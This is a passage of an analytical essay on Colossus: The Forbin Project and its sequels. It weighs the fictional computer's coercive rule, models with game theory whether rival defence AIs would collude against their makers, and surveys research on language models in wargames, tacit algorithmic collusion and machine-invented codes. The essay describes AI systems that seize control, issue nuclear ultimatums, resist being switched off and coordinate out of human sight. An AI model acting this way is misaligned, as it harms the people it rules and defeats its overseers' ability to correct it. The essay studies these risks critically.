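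These comparisons justify less than they seem to. The patient who gets the injection also gets the benefit and has usually agreed to it, but the people of Sayan-Sibirsk, the Siberian town that Colossus destroys, neither consented nor benefited. The American political philosopher John Rawls made a general version of this complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons when it adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one individual. The toddler comparison is also flawed because toddlers grow up, and the adults who look after them have to answer to other adults.

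Noessel finds coercion slightly more acceptable from a superintelligence than from people because he presumes that it would foresee dangers better, test its plans more thoroughly, and have no selfish interest in the result. He says he isn't defending authoritarian rule by people. The film does little to establish any of the qualities he presumes. Colossus talks about extending itself into more machines devoted to truth and knowledge, which sounds like an ambition of its own. Noessel also complains that the film seldom demonstrates Colossus's intelligence.

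Colossus also leaves its own mistakes out of the count. Noessel objects to the deadline it set before Sayan-Sibirsk, where people died although their government had already given in. Worse mistakes are possible, because one agent now controls every warhead and nobody can switch it off. If r is the yearly chance that Colossus itself causes a disaster as large as the war it prevents, the condition becomes

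K < (p − r) × D.

When r is as large as p, the count justifies no killings. Colossus needs to show that it is safer than the governments it replaced, but it offers only its own assurance that it is.

People could find some of these mistakes if Colossus allowed appeals. Fisher and Johnson, the programmers who try to overload it, learn of their sentence and are executed without a chance to dispute it. They are guilty, but an innocent programmer could not have appealed either. Even a ruler who cared only about the number of deaths would have a reason to hear appeals, since a wrongful execution adds a death and prevents none. Noessel makes the related complaint that a humane machine would have explained what it foresaw and why it was certain, and discussed the alternatives with the people it ruled.

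The Cold War then ended without a Colossus. Noessel credits public education, reason, some fearmongering and a great deal of patient diplomacy. By his figures, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 nuclear weapons two years before the film was made, and had fallen to 3,800 by 2019. This shows that people can step back from a nuclear confrontation without a machine forcing them to, but it doesn't prove that the risk was small. If the chance of war was 1 percent a year, people had about an 81 percent chance of avoiding it for the 21 years from the film's release to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. At 5 percent a year, they still had about a 34 percent chance. They may have been lucky, and they still have thousands of nuclear weapons.

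### Rulers who hardly hurt anyone

The Machines that run the world's economy in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" help separate the objection to killing from the objection to being ruled. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in their work. He suspects that a group opposed to the Machines has been disobeying their instructions, and he wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately to set back their opponents. They have extended Asimov's First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole, which they believe needs them, and they keep the setbacks secret so that people won't be angry.

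Byerley is horrified at first. Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its own future, because it was always subject to economic and environmental forces. Colossus makes a similar argument about freedom, but Calvin makes it better. People can't stop a drought by voting, so a benevolent machine that manages resources well might leave them with more control over their lives than they had before.

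Judged by lives lost, Asimov's Machines are clearly preferable, because they stop war and end only a few careers. Anyone who still objects to them must care about more than killing. One reason to object is that people who don't know they have a ruler can't argue with it or find out whether it is wrong about what they need. Colossus is at least open about being in charge, though this is a small advantage to people it may kill for disobeying.

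### Forbin's refusal

Forbin answers none of this in the film's last scene. When Colossus tells him that in time he will regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love", he replies "Never!" He has no means of disobeying and can only withhold his approval, which Colossus can't order him to give. Anne Hamilton, in a reader's review of the sequel, calls his defiance "the face of hope" and says the scene is the main reason the film is her favourite.

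The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* (2017) finds a familiar message in the film, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. This fits Forbin's last word, and probably how most of the audience feels. But the film makes the choice easy, because no human starts a war in it and viewers never see the harm that the freedom to be idiotic might do. The film also doesn't quite set human folly against surrender, because the most foolish thing anyone does in it is to surrender control by giving Colossus the missiles and sealing the mountain.

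Pynadath expects "Never!" to be a more common response to Colossus than love, though he grants that its appeal to self-interest has some logic. Jones seems to have expected otherwise, since his novel ends with a doubtful "Never?" and a great many people in the sequels come to love the machine.

### Life under Colossus

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) opens five years after the takeover. The first Colossus has designed a much larger successor, whose windowless white buildings cover most of the Isle of Wight. The island's inhabitants have been cleared out. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reprints, Colossus has kept its main promises. War and famine are over. The armies have gone, and the labour and materials they used now go into reconstruction. Colossus destroyed one or two centres of resistance with nuclear missiles, and most people approved.

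People also tolerate Colossus's method of population control. Colossus sets a birth rate for each zone of the world. If a zone exceeds it, the zone must hand over the same number of its old, incurably sick or insane people "for disposal". The narrator remarks that this isn't very popular, but is bearable for anyone who isn't "old, ill, or mad".

These killings could easily outnumber all the others. Colossus said it would solve overpopulation, and nobody seems to have asked how. The chapter gives the world's population as 4,145,273,646. If births exceeded the limits by one for every thousand people, Colossus would kill about 4.1 million that year. That would use up most of the allowance of 5 million in the table's middle case, and the killings would prevent a war only if overcrowding would have caused one.

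According to Hachette's description of *The Fall of Colossus*, Colossus also bans art and watches people constantly. It runs experiments to try to understand human emotion. In one, Dellinger reports, an artist gives his life trying to save the *Mona Lisa*. The penalty for opposing the machine is beheading. According to Hamilton's Goodreads review of the novel, the execution takes place fifteen minutes after proof.

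A religious movement called the Sect worships Colossus as God and treats Forbin, Colossus's chief human representative, as a kind of pope. Women kneel to "Father Forbin" and ask him to intercede for them, which he finds ridiculous and embarrassing. Colossus neither encourages the Sect nor stops it, and Forbin suspects that it uses the members as spies because they understand emotions and it doesn't. He also thinks their leader, Galin, is an ambitious fraud who, like him, doesn't believe Colossus is divine.

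The Sect appears to confirm Colossus's prediction that people would come to value it. But believers can inform on doubters to a machine that beheads its opponents, so it is hard to know how many believers are sincere. Approving of Colossus is also easiest for people who are young, healthy and sane.

Forbin's change of heart is even weaker evidence. Some reviewers on Goodreads note that he now loves the machine, as it said he would. In the opening chapter he is awed and fascinated by it, but he also had a breakdown during two years in captivity, and Cleo Markham, now his wife, nursed him back to health. He no longer has the will to fight. Cleo secretly loathes Colossus, though even she believes that it has never told a direct lie. She looks at the last old houses in Cowes and thinks of the free people who once lived there.

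Cleo helps lead the Fellowship, a secret group that wants to destroy Colossus. When the Sect catches her, Colossus sends her to a centre on Tahiti for an experiment based on the Roman legend of the Sabine women. A violent man repeatedly rapes her so that Colossus can find out whether a captive will come to love her captor, and she becomes attached to him. In a scathing Goodreads review, Pam Baddeley objects that Jones presents this as true fulfilment for women.

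Jones doesn't seem to have noticed how much this episode damages Colossus's case. If captives can become attached to people who abuse them, humanity's love for Colossus would be no evidence that its rule is good. Colossus also predicted that Forbin would come to love it, and he did after similar treatment, though without the sexual violence.

### The fall and the Martians

The Fellowship can't defeat Colossus alone. On a beach, Cleo receives a radio message from Martians, who offer to help. Dellinger says they claim to fear that Colossus will extend its rule to Mars. After Cleo's arrest, Forbin joins the plot and travels in disguise to Newfoundland and New York to get the Martians' instructions. He returns with a mathematical problem, which his colleague Edward Blake feeds into the machine. Colossus begins to make mistakes in its speech. It tries to warn Forbin about a threat from space that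 it has been preparing to meet, then breaks down.

Blake, who leads the Fellowship with Cleo, immediately tries to take over the world by threatening its capitals with a fleet of remote-controlled battleships that Colossus had built for public war games. Colossus had said that being dominated by other people was worse for human pride than being dominated by a machine, and Blake's actions support that claim. The two men then learn that something has left Mars and is heading for Earth.

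In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians are the planet's two moons, Phobos and Deimos, which are alive and come to Earth as black spheres. They want half of Earth's oxygen to shield Mars from the Crab Nebula's radiation. Losing it would kill about a quarter of humanity, or roughly a billion people. The back cover text on the book's Goodreads page calls Forbin the "Betrayer of Mankind" for switching off Colossus, which stood in the invaders' way.

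That is harsh, because Colossus had foreseen the danger but told Forbin only as it was breaking down, when the warning was useless. If it had explained itself earlier, he might never have helped the Martians. Noessel, writing about the film alone, wonders what would happen if hostile aliens found a humanity that had forgotten how to fight, and the sequels come close to showing this. Earth is helpless partly because Colossus abolished its armies and kept defence planning to itself.

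Forbin and Blake decide that they need Colossus back, so Blake gets into the mountain in Colorado and restarts the original machine. It horrifies them by concluding that the Martians should have their oxygen. Colossus predicts that the Sun will expand and destroy Earth, which astronomers expect in about five billion years, and it reasons that people will need Mars as a refuge. It is therefore willing to lose a billion people now for the sake of those distant descendants. Counting the lives of everyone who might ever be born can justify this and many other atrocities.

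Forbin doesn't accept it. He takes command of the old-fashioned battleships, destroys the machine that collects the oxygen, and dies in the attack. Colossus and the Martians then agree to use a smaller collector, which takes the oxygen slowly enough for life on Earth to continue normally. One reader on Goodreads reasonably asks why they hadn't done that earlier. Colossus had begun to look for a compromise while Forbin was out of contact, so his attack may not have caused the change. But its first answer would have killed a billion people unnecessarily, and under its usual rules it would have beheaded anyone who acted against it.

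The sequels present Colossus more favourably than the first novel in one respect, because they show that it can end war and famine and that people may need its protection. But Jones had to bring in Martians to create that need, and he also added the disposals and the experiments, which are crueller than most of what Colossus does in the first book. Dellinger reports that in the end Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. This arrangement is milder than the one in the broadcast, which had no end date. But Colossus has the nuclear weapons again, so it will presumably decide when people have learned enough.

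## Would rival defence computers join forces?

Colossus could not have ruled anyone if Guardian had stayed loyal to Moscow. The Soviet missiles would still have been aimed at the United States, and the two governments would have been roughly where they started, except that computers would have replaced the generals. The takeover therefore depends on the claim, which Jones and Ellison both make without argument, that machines built by enemies have more in common with each other than with their makers.

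USC suggests seeing Colossus and Guardian as children of the post-war years who rebel against their parents and settle the Cold War on their own terms. That may explain why an audience in 1970 could accept the alliance, but not why two defence computers would form one.

### Agreement and absorption

Jones's computers talk and then merge by agreement. In Ellison's story AM links itself up, and in some retellings the American machine absorbs the other two. Absorption only requires one machine to be strong enough to take over another without its consent. An agreement is harder to explain, because either machine could refuse, so each must expect to gain.

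In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) name three ways that dealings between AI systems can go wrong. Miscoordination is when systems share a goal but fail to act together. Conflict is when systems with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for one and no worse for the others. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people didn't want, usually secret and harmful to others.

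The American and Soviet governments built Colossus and Guardian with conflict in mind, but the two computers colluded. They did so fairly openly, communicating on screens in front of both governments.

### The same move under two goals

Suppose each machine must choose whether to join the other or stay apart. Joining means opening its plans to the other machine and firing only by joint decision. If each machine's only goal is to prevent war, both get the same score, because a nuclear war is equally a failure for both. The scores in this table are invented and give the percentage chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next fifty years.

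| Goal: prevent war | Guardian joins | Guardian stays apart |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus joins | 99 for both | 75 for both |
| Colossus stays apart | 75 for both | 80 for both |

A one-sided offer scores worst, because a government that discovers its computer has given away its secrets may panic. Colossus should therefore join only if it thinks Guardian is likely enough to do the same. If p is the chance that Guardian joins, joining is better when

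99p + 75(1 − p) > 75p + 80(1 − p), which means p > 5/29, or about 17 percent.

The machines can gain this modest level of confidence by talking. Both prefer the outcome in the top left box, so neither gains by lying. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces what it will do and the others follow.

Sharing a goal isn't always enough for two systems to cooperate, though. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had them make way for emergency vehicles. The American copy learned to pull over to the right and the Indian copy to the left. Each rule was good on its own, but together the copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Colossus and Guardian avoid this kind of problem by starting with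 multiplication, which is the same in the United States and the Soviet Union.

Now suppose that each machine's goal is to defend its own country. The choices are the same, but each machine now has its own score, which is how safe its country is, out of 100.

| Goal: defend my country | Guardian joins | Guardian stays apart |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus joins | US 80, USSR 80 | US 20, USSR 95 |
| Colossus stays apart | US 95, USSR 20 | US 60, USSR 60 |

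If Guardian joins, Colossus gets 80 by joining too and 95 by staying apart. If Guardian stays apart, Colossus gets 20 by joining and 60 by staying apart. Colossus therefore does better by staying apart in either case, and Guardian reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both stay apart and get 60 each, although they could have had 80 each by joining. If Colossus joined anyway, it would be helping Moscow at its own side's expense, as a spy does.

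Loyal machines could still cooperate by trading information a little at a time, with each stopping for good if the other cheats. A machine that cheats then gains 15 points once (95 instead of 80) but loses 20 points in every later round (60 instead of 80). Honesty is therefore worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 15/35, or about 43 percent. This would work well for exchanging theorems or radar data, but not for handing over control of missiles, because a machine that has given up its arsenal has no way to punish a cheat.

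Greater intelligence doesn't change the numbers in either table, but it might help loyal machines make promises that the other side can check. Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. Two programs that could read each other's code might each prove that it will join only if the other does. That removes the boxes in which one machine joins alone, and leaves a choice between 80 and 60. Most of the work on such schemes is still theoretical.

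Even a successful alliance between rival defence computers would be more like an arms-control treaty than a merger. Each machine would leave as soon as the alliance harmed its own country, and neither would agree to bomb its own citizens. To rule as Colossus and Guardian do in Jones's novel, both machines would need to care about something other than their countries.

Whether the machines merge depends more on the goals their builders set than on how clever the machines are. Builders could easily confuse "prevent war" with "defend the United States", because on an ordinary day both goals require a computer to watch for attacks and deter them. The difference matters only when another machine offers to join. Jones's President wants protection for his own country, while *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* takes the machine's goal to be preventing war. Perhaps nobody in the story noticed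 that these were different instructions.

Ellison's machines fit neither table, because he said that AM was programmed only for war. If the Chinese, Russian and American computers each have orders to kill the people of the other two countries, and none has orders to protect anybody, their orders don't conflict. Killing everyone would satisfy all three sets of orders, and the computers could do it faster together. Ellison never says this, but it would explain why three computers in the middle of a world war might join without a struggle.

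### The ultimatum

After the governments cut the link, the machines demand it back and threaten to fire. The leaders can restore the link or refuse, and the machines can then carry out the threat or back down. Let s be the harm one missile does, c the harm a government expects from giving in, and q the chance that the machine really fires. For a single missile, refusing makes sense if

q × s < c.

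But Colossus has many missiles and can repeat the demand. A government that will give in after the third missile would have done better to give in before the first. It should refuse only if it thinks the machine is bluffing, or if it would rather be hit by any number of missiles than obey. The two leaders appear to think the machines are bluffing.

After the launch, the leaders no longer have to guess. The missiles are in the air, nobody can recall them, and only the machines can shoot them down. The leaders have to restore the link in time for an interception. The film doesn't give a flight time, so this estimate uses 33 minutes, the shortest that American planners expected. If the engineers need 20 minutes to reconnect the lines and the interceptor needs 5, the leaders have 8 minutes to decide. If they take longer, they will lose the town even if they surrender completely.

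This is roughly what happens to the Soviets, who are trying to reconnect Guardian when the warhead lands. Setting such a tight deadline was poor bargaining, because a threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying will save them, and the Soviet leader might have concluded that it wouldn't. But after the strike, nobody could think Colossus was bluffing.

A human leader would have trouble making this threat believable. If an American president said he would destroy a Siberian town unless Moscow reconnected a communications line, Moscow would doubt it, because the Soviets could destroy an American town in return. Colossus has no town of its own to lose, and Guardian, the only machine that could retaliate, is on its side. Colossus also doesn't have to face voters, generals or its own conscience. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest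 that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because people have less control over it.

But this threat would not be credible from a machine loyal to its country. A loyal Colossus might fire at Siberia to defend the United States, though that would be rather extreme, but it would not let a Soviet missile fly towards Texas until the Americans restored the link. It would have shot the missile down at once, and the President could have kept the line cut. The ultimatum therefore works for the same reason as the merger, which is that the machines are not loyal to their countries.

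### Would real AIs side with each other?

Some people who worry about AI think Jones was broadly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that twenty superintelligent machines with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He reasoned that each side in a bargain must be able to judge whether the other will keep it. Such machines might do this by examining each other's code, but people can't reason reliably about such code.

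A reader's summary of *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* gives the analogy of a developing country's leader who tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other. The nations understand each other far better than the leader understands either of them, so they see through the scheme and outmanoeuvre the leader.

History only partly supports the idea that rivals join forces. The European powers divided most of Africa among themselves without fighting each other, but they went to war in 1914. In the 1950s and 1960s Egypt got a dam from the Soviet Union and wheat from the United States, so a weaker country can sometimes benefit from the rivalry between two powers. Powers that understand each other are better at making deals, but they still need a reason to make them.

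Yudkowsky's machines could join forces without sharing a goal, as long as each expects to gain more by dividing the world than by fighting over it, and cares little about what happens to people. The second condition again depends on the machines' goals, since any of the twenty that really cared about people would have a reason to refuse the deal or to warn them.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, thinks people can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, without making them less intelligent. He argues that collusion is fragile because every participant has to go along with it and trust the others to do the same. Designers can make this difficult by using many systems, giving them different goals and information, and limiting what they can say to one another. They can also reward a system for reporting the others.

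The more systems join a plot, the harder it is to keep secret, provided they act independently. If each system has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret, two will keep it about 90 percent of the time, but twenty will keep it only about 36 percent of the time. Twenty copies of one model might all make the same choice, in which case they would be little more likely than a single copy to reveal the plot.

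Drexler recommends "open agencies", in which AI systems with different roles work on a problem under human guidance, instead of a single opaque agent. A critic objected that if you divide an AI into separate services, either the parts are too limited to matter or one of them is dangerous by itself. Drexler replied that his claim about collusion doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. That answers the first half of the objection, but a part that is dangerous by itself can do harm without colluding. Others grant that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but ask what good this does if somebody builds stronger ones a few months later.

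Colossus and Guardian break nearly all of Drexler's rules. There are only two of them, they may well have the same goal, they remember everything, and they can communicate privately. No third machine has any reason to report them. But their makers could hardly have followed Drexler's advice, because it depends on one designer arranging all the systems. Each government designed one computer in secret and learned about the other after it was too late to change either.

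### Language models as rival leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which copies of the same language model controlled eight imaginary nations. They tested five models, the most capable of which was GPT-4. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. It could also send any number of messages, including private ones to a single nation, so the models had something like the link between Colossus and Guardian.

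The nations tended to fall into arms races. All five models escalated at some point, even in a scenario that began without an attack, and all built up their forces although they could have disarmed. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, on a scale that gives 60 points to a nuclear strike. Nuclear strikes made up 0.21 percent of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training launched nuclear strikes in about 7 percent of its actions.

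These models are now very old, and the study's design matters more than the scores. Rivera and colleagues gave each nation its own history and aims. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to keep it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals. Their results therefore apply to the table in which each machine defends its own country, but provide very little evidence about machines that only want to prevent war.

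Payne used newer models and a more demanding game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their actions didn't have to match their announcements.

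At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Of the three that occurred, only one was deliberate. The other two happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more drastic one, to imitate accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. At most, a losing model reduced its attacks.

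This is weaker evidence against Jones than it looks, even though his machines join within a day and these would not make even a symbolic concession. Payne scored the game by territory, and whatever one side gained the other lost, so there was almost nothing to agree on. Two copies of Colossus couldn't have merged in it either, unless they had ignored the rules for winning. The game shows how models behave when somebody tells them to beat a rival, but not whether they would look for common ground if they had some.

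The games that models played against themselves bear on another theory about cooperation. Some philosophers argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning as a way similar AI systems might avoid conflict. It would let even loyal machines merge, since matching choices would leave only the boxes with 80 and 60. Critics object that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, however similar the two are.

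In Payne's games, copies of the same model weren't reliably restrained with each other. Claude against Claude had reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Gemini against Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Only GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This is thin evidence, because each model played itself only once and the scoring again gave the copies little reason to cooperate. But it suggests that being alike isn't enough to make models cooperate.

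Payne's results on threats also help test whether the ultimatum is plausible. In the 268 cases where he could see the response to a nuclear move, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time. The threats that worked mostly came from a side that had already shown it would act, which fits the way Colossus gets its link back. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its typical peak rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then ordered a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before time ran out.

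A deadline often made the losing side attack in Payne's games, but in the film it makes the leaders obey. They have given away their missiles, so they cannot attack. If the Soviets had kept even a few missiles under human control, the ultimatum might have started the war that Colossus wanted to prevent. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, whose other features may have contributed to the attacks.

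*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), the largest study, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the wording and the country, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. These results are far milder than Payne's, probably because these were single questions, with no opponent to respond and no score to win.

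Jensen and colleagues also asked the models about arms control, which is the closest these studies come to the offer Colossus makes. The models could cooperate with an agreement or decline. GLM, a Chinese model, declined 72 percent of the time and Gemini 69 percent, while ERNIE, another Chinese model, cooperated in 59 percent of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 56 percent. In a small sample where the models could reject both options, 14 of 24 answers did so, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Going by the second table, a loyal machine should do the same, cooperating in steps and keeping the means to stop.

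The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different strategies. Either way, the assigned role changed the advice, which supports the view that the instructions matter more than the machine. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, so a single answer is also a poor guide to what a model would do next time.

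In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Two identical computers, one working in English and the other in Russian, might therefore disagree about whether to fire.

Models haven't been very good at sharing, either. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which groups of models had to fish in a common lake, graze a common pasture or limit pollution without ruining the resource. Restraint would have helped everyone in the group, but even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource going in only 54 percent of cases. Current models may well do better.

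None of these experiments reproduces the situation in the novel. To do that, researchers would have to give two models command of opposing arsenals, tell both to prevent war, and let them hand control to a joint authority. They could then change only the goal, to defending one country, and see whether the models still merged. This experiment would be cheap and more informative about Jones's plot than many more games scored by territory.

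### Prices that rise together

The best evidence that rival machines can cooperate without being told to comes from pricing in shops and petrol stations. Economists call collusion tacit when the parties never communicate about it. Each seller learns that cutting its price leads to a price war, so it stops making cuts.

Calvano and colleagues (2020), whose work Hammond and colleagues cite, showed in a simulated market that simple learning programs can do this. Each program set a price, saw its profit, and gradually adjusted. The programs ended up charging more than competition would allow, and they enforced the high prices. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had told them to cooperate or given them a way to communicate. Fish and colleagues (2024) later found similar behaviour in language models that set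 prices, and harmless-looking changes to the models' instructions altered how high the prices went.

Something similar seems to have happened in Germany, where pricing software spread among petrol stations from 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to Hammond and colleagues, they found that profit margins rose by 9 percent at stations with competitors, and by 28 percent in markets with two stations. Margins in those two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted the software. If the programs had just become better at predicting demand, a single adopter should have gained as well. Collusion would produce this pattern, but the economists inferred it from prices and didn't see inside the programs.

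High prices alone don't prove collusion, and can come from something closer to an arms race than an alliance. In 2011 two Amazon sellers used programs that each set the price of a biology textbook based on the other's price. One program charged about 0.998 times the second's price, and the second charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it passed $23 million before anybody noticed. Neither program had learned anything, and nobody was going to buy the book at that price.

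The pricing programs show that machines working for competitors can settle into an arrangement that suits both, which the simulated crises do not show. But a petrol station can change its price many times a day, so a mistake costs it little money and it can always punish a rival later. A computer that hands over its missiles can no longer correct its mistake or punish its rival. The programs also kept working for the station owners, who made more money at their customers' expense. To parallel Colossus, the programs would have had to join forces against the owners.

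### Codes that nobody designed

The language that Colossus and Guardian invent is one of the more realistic parts of the film. Hammond and colleagues note that learning systems can develop signals whose meanings nobody set in advance and that people may be unable to interpret. They also discuss models that hide messages in ordinary text, but Colossus and Guardian communicate openly.

In one early experiment, Foerster and colleagues (2016) gave learning programs a riddle about prisoners. A guard takes one prisoner at a time, chosen at random, into a room with a light switch. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly declares that everyone has been in the room, but they all die if the declaration is wrong. They can communicate only by leaving the light on or off. The programs began with no agreed meaning for the light and worked one out by trial and error. With three prisoners, the code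 was simple enough for the researchers to write down as a set of rules. So people can sometimes read a code that machines invent, though one built by two computers as large as Colossus and Guardian would take longer to decipher.

A year later Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook's research laboratory, trained programs to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. When two programs improved by practising against each other, their language drifted away from English and they could no longer bargain with people. The researchers wanted programs that could, so they kept one of the two fixed. Newspapers reported instead that Facebook had shut down its robots in alarm.

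The programs' score depended on the bargain they struck, and correct English added nothing to it. They didn't abandon English for privacy, and Colossus too may have abandoned it only because it was slow. As a precaution, when Colossus first asked for the link, before it had made any threats, Forbin could have agreed on condition that both machines used a language people could read, at a speed they could follow. If Colossus had rejected that condition, Forbin would have learned something important while he could still refuse the link.

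The programs that bargained over hats were competing, unlike the prisoners, but their language drifted too. A private code is therefore weak evidence of an alliance, and what the machines use it for is better evidence. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when speakers can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it, messages carry less information the further apart the speakers' interests are, because the listener has more reason to expect lies. If Colossus and Guardian had both been loyal to their own countries, they could still have exchanged theorems, which each can verify for itself, but they would have had little reason to believe each other about where the missiles were aimed.

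## What can these stories tell us about real AI?

Jones and Ellison could only guess how a thinking machine would behave. Readers now have real AI systems to compare with Colossus and AM, and disagree about whether the two writers foresaw anything. Some people also suspect that such stories have made real systems behave worse, because language models learn from text that includes science fiction.

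### Reviews and sales

When Jones's novel reached the United States in January 1967, Kirkus Reviews called its impact "stunning" and praised his "precision and assurance". Sargent's film pleased critics more than the public. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* enjoyed its humour and intelligence, though he thought it was no *Dr. Strangelove*. He recommended it to anyone who wanted to see a film but had "nothing special in mind".

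Universal first showed the film to the public at a single New York cinema, without publicity, and it took $7,473 in its first week. The trade paper *Variety* recorded a total gross of $308,828, against a budget of $2 million. The true gross was higher, because *Variety* counted only the cinemas it tracked. At the average 1970 ticket price of about $1.55, the recorded gross represents only about 200,000 tickets.

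The film's reputation later improved. It was nominated for a Hugo in 1971, and in 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*. Universal later planned a remake, at one point starring Will Smith, but it fell through.

Ellison's story has lasted longer. The 1995 game based on it sold badly, but it won awards and a cult following, and it came out on PlayStation, Xbox and Switch in March 2025. Union Square & Co. scheduled a separate edition of *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* for 1 September 2026. The 128-page book adds a new foreword, photographs and essays to the 6,500-word story, which the publisher promotes as "scarily relevant".

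### Claims of prescience

Jim's blog post *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970* (2026) suggests that *Colossus* may turn out to be the most prophetic film ever made. CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) makes a milder claim in its title.

The blog post supports its claim by summarising the plot in modern language. In its account, a "tech bro" persuades a president to give an AI control of the country's defences, the AI takes over and watches everyone, and the inventor uses the crisis to coerce an employee into sex. The claim of coercion is wrong, because the affair starts as a ruse to fool Colossus and turns into a real romance. The rest describes the film fairly but not the world in 2026, where no government is known to have given a computer launch authority.

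Hill makes a better comparison in *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This*, an anniversary piece. He argues that software that helps plan military strikes and deportations gives the people who carry out its suggestions "a layer of moral deniability". This fits the President well, since he is delighted to pass his responsibility to a machine. It fits life under Colossus less well, because an officer can refuse to follow a targeting program, while Colossus may destroy a city if anyone refuses to obey it. Hill also thought that AI much smarter than people would probably never exist, a prediction that looks weaker now than when he made it.

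The best argument that *Colossus* was prescient is that its computer never malfunctions. It carries out its orders in a way that its makers hate, and they can't correct it because they designed it so that nobody could. AI researchers still worry about both problems. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, described them before Jones did. In the journal *Science* in 1960, he warned about machines that people can't interfere with once they have started them, and wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. This is very nearly the plot of *Colossus*, which Jones published six years later. Jones deserves credit for showing what it might be like to live with a machine that was given the wrong purpose.

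Even a close match between a story and the real world could be luck. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet and Majumdar, 2025) collects important decisions by fictional AIs and robots from 824 works. If each work had a 1 percent chance of resembling the real future by accident, about eight would, and people would call them prophetic.

Jones also got some things wrong. He put his computer inside a mountain, where only a small staff could use it, whereas companies now run many copies of a model in ordinary data centres and let almost anybody talk to it. Colossus starts with mathematics and needs a voice built for it, while language models learned to write fluently before they were any good at arithmetic.

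### Whether fiction counts as evidence

USC is much more critical of the film, calling its critique "so obvious and implausible at its center as to be disarmingly ineffectual". It considers it obvious that computers with too much intelligence and power might dominate people, but implausible that both superpowers would irrevocably hand over their missiles with hardly anyone objecting.

The first complaint is weak, because people often ignore obvious warnings. The second is stronger, because real governments have been far more careful than Jones's President. But serious strategists have proposed handing over part of the decision, as Lowther and McGiffin did in 2019. The essay also objects that the scenario would hardly have seemed near in 1970, which is reasonable for that year.

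WPS News' *Skynet, Colossus, and the Problem With Science-Fiction Apocalypses* (2026) stresses that physical realities and human decisions determine what AI can do. This is true, but it's a better argument against AM, which can apparently do anything, than against Colossus, which gets its missiles, cameras and voice from people.

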